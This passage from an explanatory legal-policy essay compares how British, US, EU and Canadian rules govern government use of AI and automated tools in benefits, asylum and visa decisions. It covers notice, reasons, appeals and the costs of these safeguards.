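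Almost every asylum claim involves such data, so the stricter rule would apply if GPT-4o decided claims alone. The Home Office says caseworkers decide them. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires decision makers to consider how far a decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

Even a demanding definition might miss the problem with summaries, because the test concerns human involvement in *taking the decision*. A caseworker who thinks hard about a claim for an hour, weighs the country notes and writes a careful refusal is plainly involved in taking it. But if she worked from a summary that left out a police visit, the claimant is no better off for her care. The lawmakers seem to have imagined a careless person approving a machine's verdict and overlooked the careful person who works from a machine's incomplete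 account.

Claimants are left with the general duties of data protection law, which apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The legal opinion on the asylum tools also considers these duties. The Home Office must process personal data fairly and transparently and keep it accurate, and people can ask for a copy of their data. An exemption lets the department withhold data to the extent that disclosure would prejudice immigration control, but showing a claimant a summary of her own words seems unlikely to do that.

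### Secret formulas in Idaho and Houston

In the United States, the Due Process Clause protects people against the state whether or not a decision was automated. *K.W. v. Armstrong* began after Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities who received care at home. An assessor interviewed each person, and a formula turned the answers into a budget. When families asked why their budgets had dropped, the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret.

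The court made the state disclose the formula. According to Richard Eppink, the civil liberties lawyer who brought the case, his experts found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its original records because of data errors and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled for a class of about 4,000 people. He found that the formula was too unreliable to set budgets, that the notices did not explain why a budget had changed, and that the appeals had no clear standards. He also required the state to make sure that people who could not argue their own appeal had someone suitable to help them.

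*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017) concerned a school district that used low ratings to end teachers' contracts. The district based the ratings partly on how pupils' test results compared with the predictions of a private company's software. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the resulting scores because the company kept its method secret. Correcting one teacher's score could also have meant recalculating everyone else's, so the district did not correct mistakes promptly even when it knew of them.

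The district asked Judge Stephen Smith to dismiss the case without a trial. He threw out some of the claims but let the procedural claim go forward, reasoning that teachers with no way to verify their scores could lose their jobs by mistake. He would not force the company to disclose its secrets, but concluded that if a method has to stay secret, the remedy is for the district to stop using it to fire people. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to end contracts based on scores that nobody could verify.

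An agency that uses a language model can satisfy both rulings fairly easily if it keeps full records, because the claimant's lawyer can then run the same case through the model again, which the Houston teachers could not do. But the maker may withdraw the model before the case reaches court, and then nobody can repeat the result.

Other courts don't have to follow either ruling, and the Houston case never went to trial. Both rulings also apply only to people with a protected interest, which a scholar with a grant or a student abroad may not have.

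### The federal memorandum and the states

The White House budget office also instructs federal agencies on AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, the day after DOGE sent most of the notices cancelling humanities grants. The memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that some uses qualify, including decisions on who gets or keeps critical federal benefits. A tool can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

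An agency that uses a summariser could argue that the file is the "principal basis" and the summary only a guide to it. An agency that thinks a tool on the presumed list does not qualify can also explain why in writing to its own chief AI officer.

For the tools that do qualify, the memorandum sets seven minimum practices:

- testing before use
- an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for the staff who use the tool
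- human oversight
- a remedy or appeal for people it affects
- feedback from users and the public

An agency must stop using a tool that doesn't comply. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool if following it would increase the risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

The Biden administration's memorandum, which this one replaced, also told agencies to notify people when AI had meaningfully influenced a decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits. The new list has no such duty, which makes an appeal less useful to people who never learn that AI influenced the decision.

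Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. It is hard for outsiders to judge how far they have done so, because agencies publish inventories of their AI tools and summaries of waivers but don't have to publish the tests or assessments. In its inventory released in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration agents were already using, as high-impact, although ICE had not yet completed its impact assessment. The inventory also included a tool that uses language models to summarise tips from the public to ICE. People accused in a tip would not know that the summary existed. The memorandum does not give people a right they can enforce in court, so the main check on an agency is the budget office.

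The memorandum does not cover state agencies. In 2025, Kentucky passed one of the broadest state laws on the subject. It requires state bodies to disclose when they use generative AI to make a decision about a person or to produce material that informs one, which would cover a summary or a draft. Since 2019, Idaho has barred builders of pretrial risk-scoring software from hiding its method as a trade secret and has let defendants see the calculations behind their own scores. Nevada has not yet passed an equivalent law for unemployment appeals.

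### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the clearest about covering systems that only help officials decide. It has applied to federal departments since 2020 and covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision maker. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, from slight, easily reversed effects (level I) to very serious, permanent effects (level IV).

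At every level, the department has to test the system for bias before launch, monitor it, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. From level II, it also has to tell people in plain language that it uses the system, have outside experts review it, and give a meaningful explanation with every refusal. At levels III and IV, a human must also make the final decision.

The Directive covers tools that assist with decisions, but the department usually decides whether a tool counts as one. Canadian visa officers use Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that displays data from many applications in rows and offers standard wording for refusals. The immigration department says that Chinook neither uses AI nor makes decisions, and that the Directive doesn't apply to it. Evidence in a 2022 court case showed that officers did not keep their Chinook spreadsheets, so an applicant could not check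 afterwards what the officer had seen.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur who had been refused a work permit argued that Chinook had decided his application. Justice Henry Brown accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He wrote that his job was to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of any use of AI by an officer, and that to do otherwise would "elevate process over substance". He dismissed the case.

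That approach is sensible if the record is complete and the reasons are the officer's own. A refusal that ignored an important document would fail the test whether or not the officer used software. But a program that supplies standard reasons can make a poor decision look reasonable, and the applicant then has to explain a mistake he can't see. Justice Brown's approach is almost the reverse of the one in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, where the families needed to know how the process worked before they could show that the result was wrong.

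### The safeguards side by side

| | European Union | Britain | United States | Canada (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a tool was used | Solely automated decisions; from December 2027 also high-risk tools that assist | Only without meaningful human involvement | No general federal duty; some states | Level II and above, even for partial use |
| Reasons | Explanation of a solely automated decision; from December 2027 also of an assisting tool's role | Information about a solely automated decision; otherwise ordinary law | Due process, if the person has a protected interest | Meaningful explanation with refusals from level II |
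| Access to the model's output | Request for personal data | The same, with an immigration exemption | Where needed to contest the decision, as in *K.W.*, usually through a lawsuit | Request under privacy or information law |
| Human review | On request after most solely automated decisions; trained overseers from December 2027 | On request after a solely automated decision | Oversight of high-impact federal tools | Human final decision at levels III and IV |
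| Appeal | Right to contest, plus national appeals | The same; most refused asylum seekers can go to a tribunal | Hearing, if the person has a protected interest | Existing appeals, which the department must explain |
| Suspension during appeal | Depends on national law | Removal usually waits for an asylum appeal made from within the country | Required for welfare by *Goldberg*, not for disability insurance by *Mathews* | Not in the Directive |

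None of the rules on automated decisions requires an agency to keep paying a person during an appeal. This is a large omission, because someone who loses an income in March and wins the appeal in December has gone nine months without it, whatever notice they got about the software. Where that protection exists, it comes from older law on the benefit or status at stake.

### Whether such duties slow help to people in need

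The usual objection to all these duties, and a serious one, is that they make people wait longer for benefits. Suppose an office receives 5,000 new claims a month, and a new tool would cut the wait for a decision by six weeks. If an impact assessment, outside review and testing delay the launch by six months, 30,000 people each wait six weeks longer than they needed to. A European legislator who defends the AI Act should be able to explain to them why that delay is justified.

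The six weeks are only a forecast until somebody has tested the tool. Nevada also expected large savings, but its tests found drafts that cited the wrong law. Many of the duties, such as telling people about the tool, apply after it has done its work and take very little effort.

The objection is strongest against rules that treat approvals and refusals alike. The AI Act counts a tool that evaluates eligibility as high-risk even if it only approves people. In Britain, software that granted the strongest asylum claims by itself would need a specific legal basis, because it would use data on religion or politics. That requirement would probably do little for the people it approved. Canada's immigration department automates some favourable findings within the Directive. Since 2018 it has used software to sort some visitor visa applications. The software can find routine applicants eligible but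 cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and officers assess the rest. The department rated the system at level II in its published assessment.

Quick approvals also carry a risk in benefits offices, because an agency that pays someone by mistake may later ask for the money back, as Michigan and Australia did. A lighter rule for approvals would be safer if the agency could not reclaim money from people who had answered honestly.

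Continuing payments during appeals costs an agency less than the total it pays out, because it already owed the money to people who win. In a hypothetical case, an agency stops paying 1,000 people $500 a month each, 300 of them appeal, and appeals take four months. Paying all 300 during their appeals costs $600,000. If 60% of them win, the agency owed $360,000 of that anyway, so the extra cost is $240,000, less whatever it recovers from those who lose.

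The United States has run a version of this for decades in the disability programme at issue in *Mathews*. Eldridge lost in 1976, but since the 1980s Congress has let people in his position ask for payments to continue until a judge has heard their appeal against a finding that their disability has ended. They generally have to repay the money if they lose.
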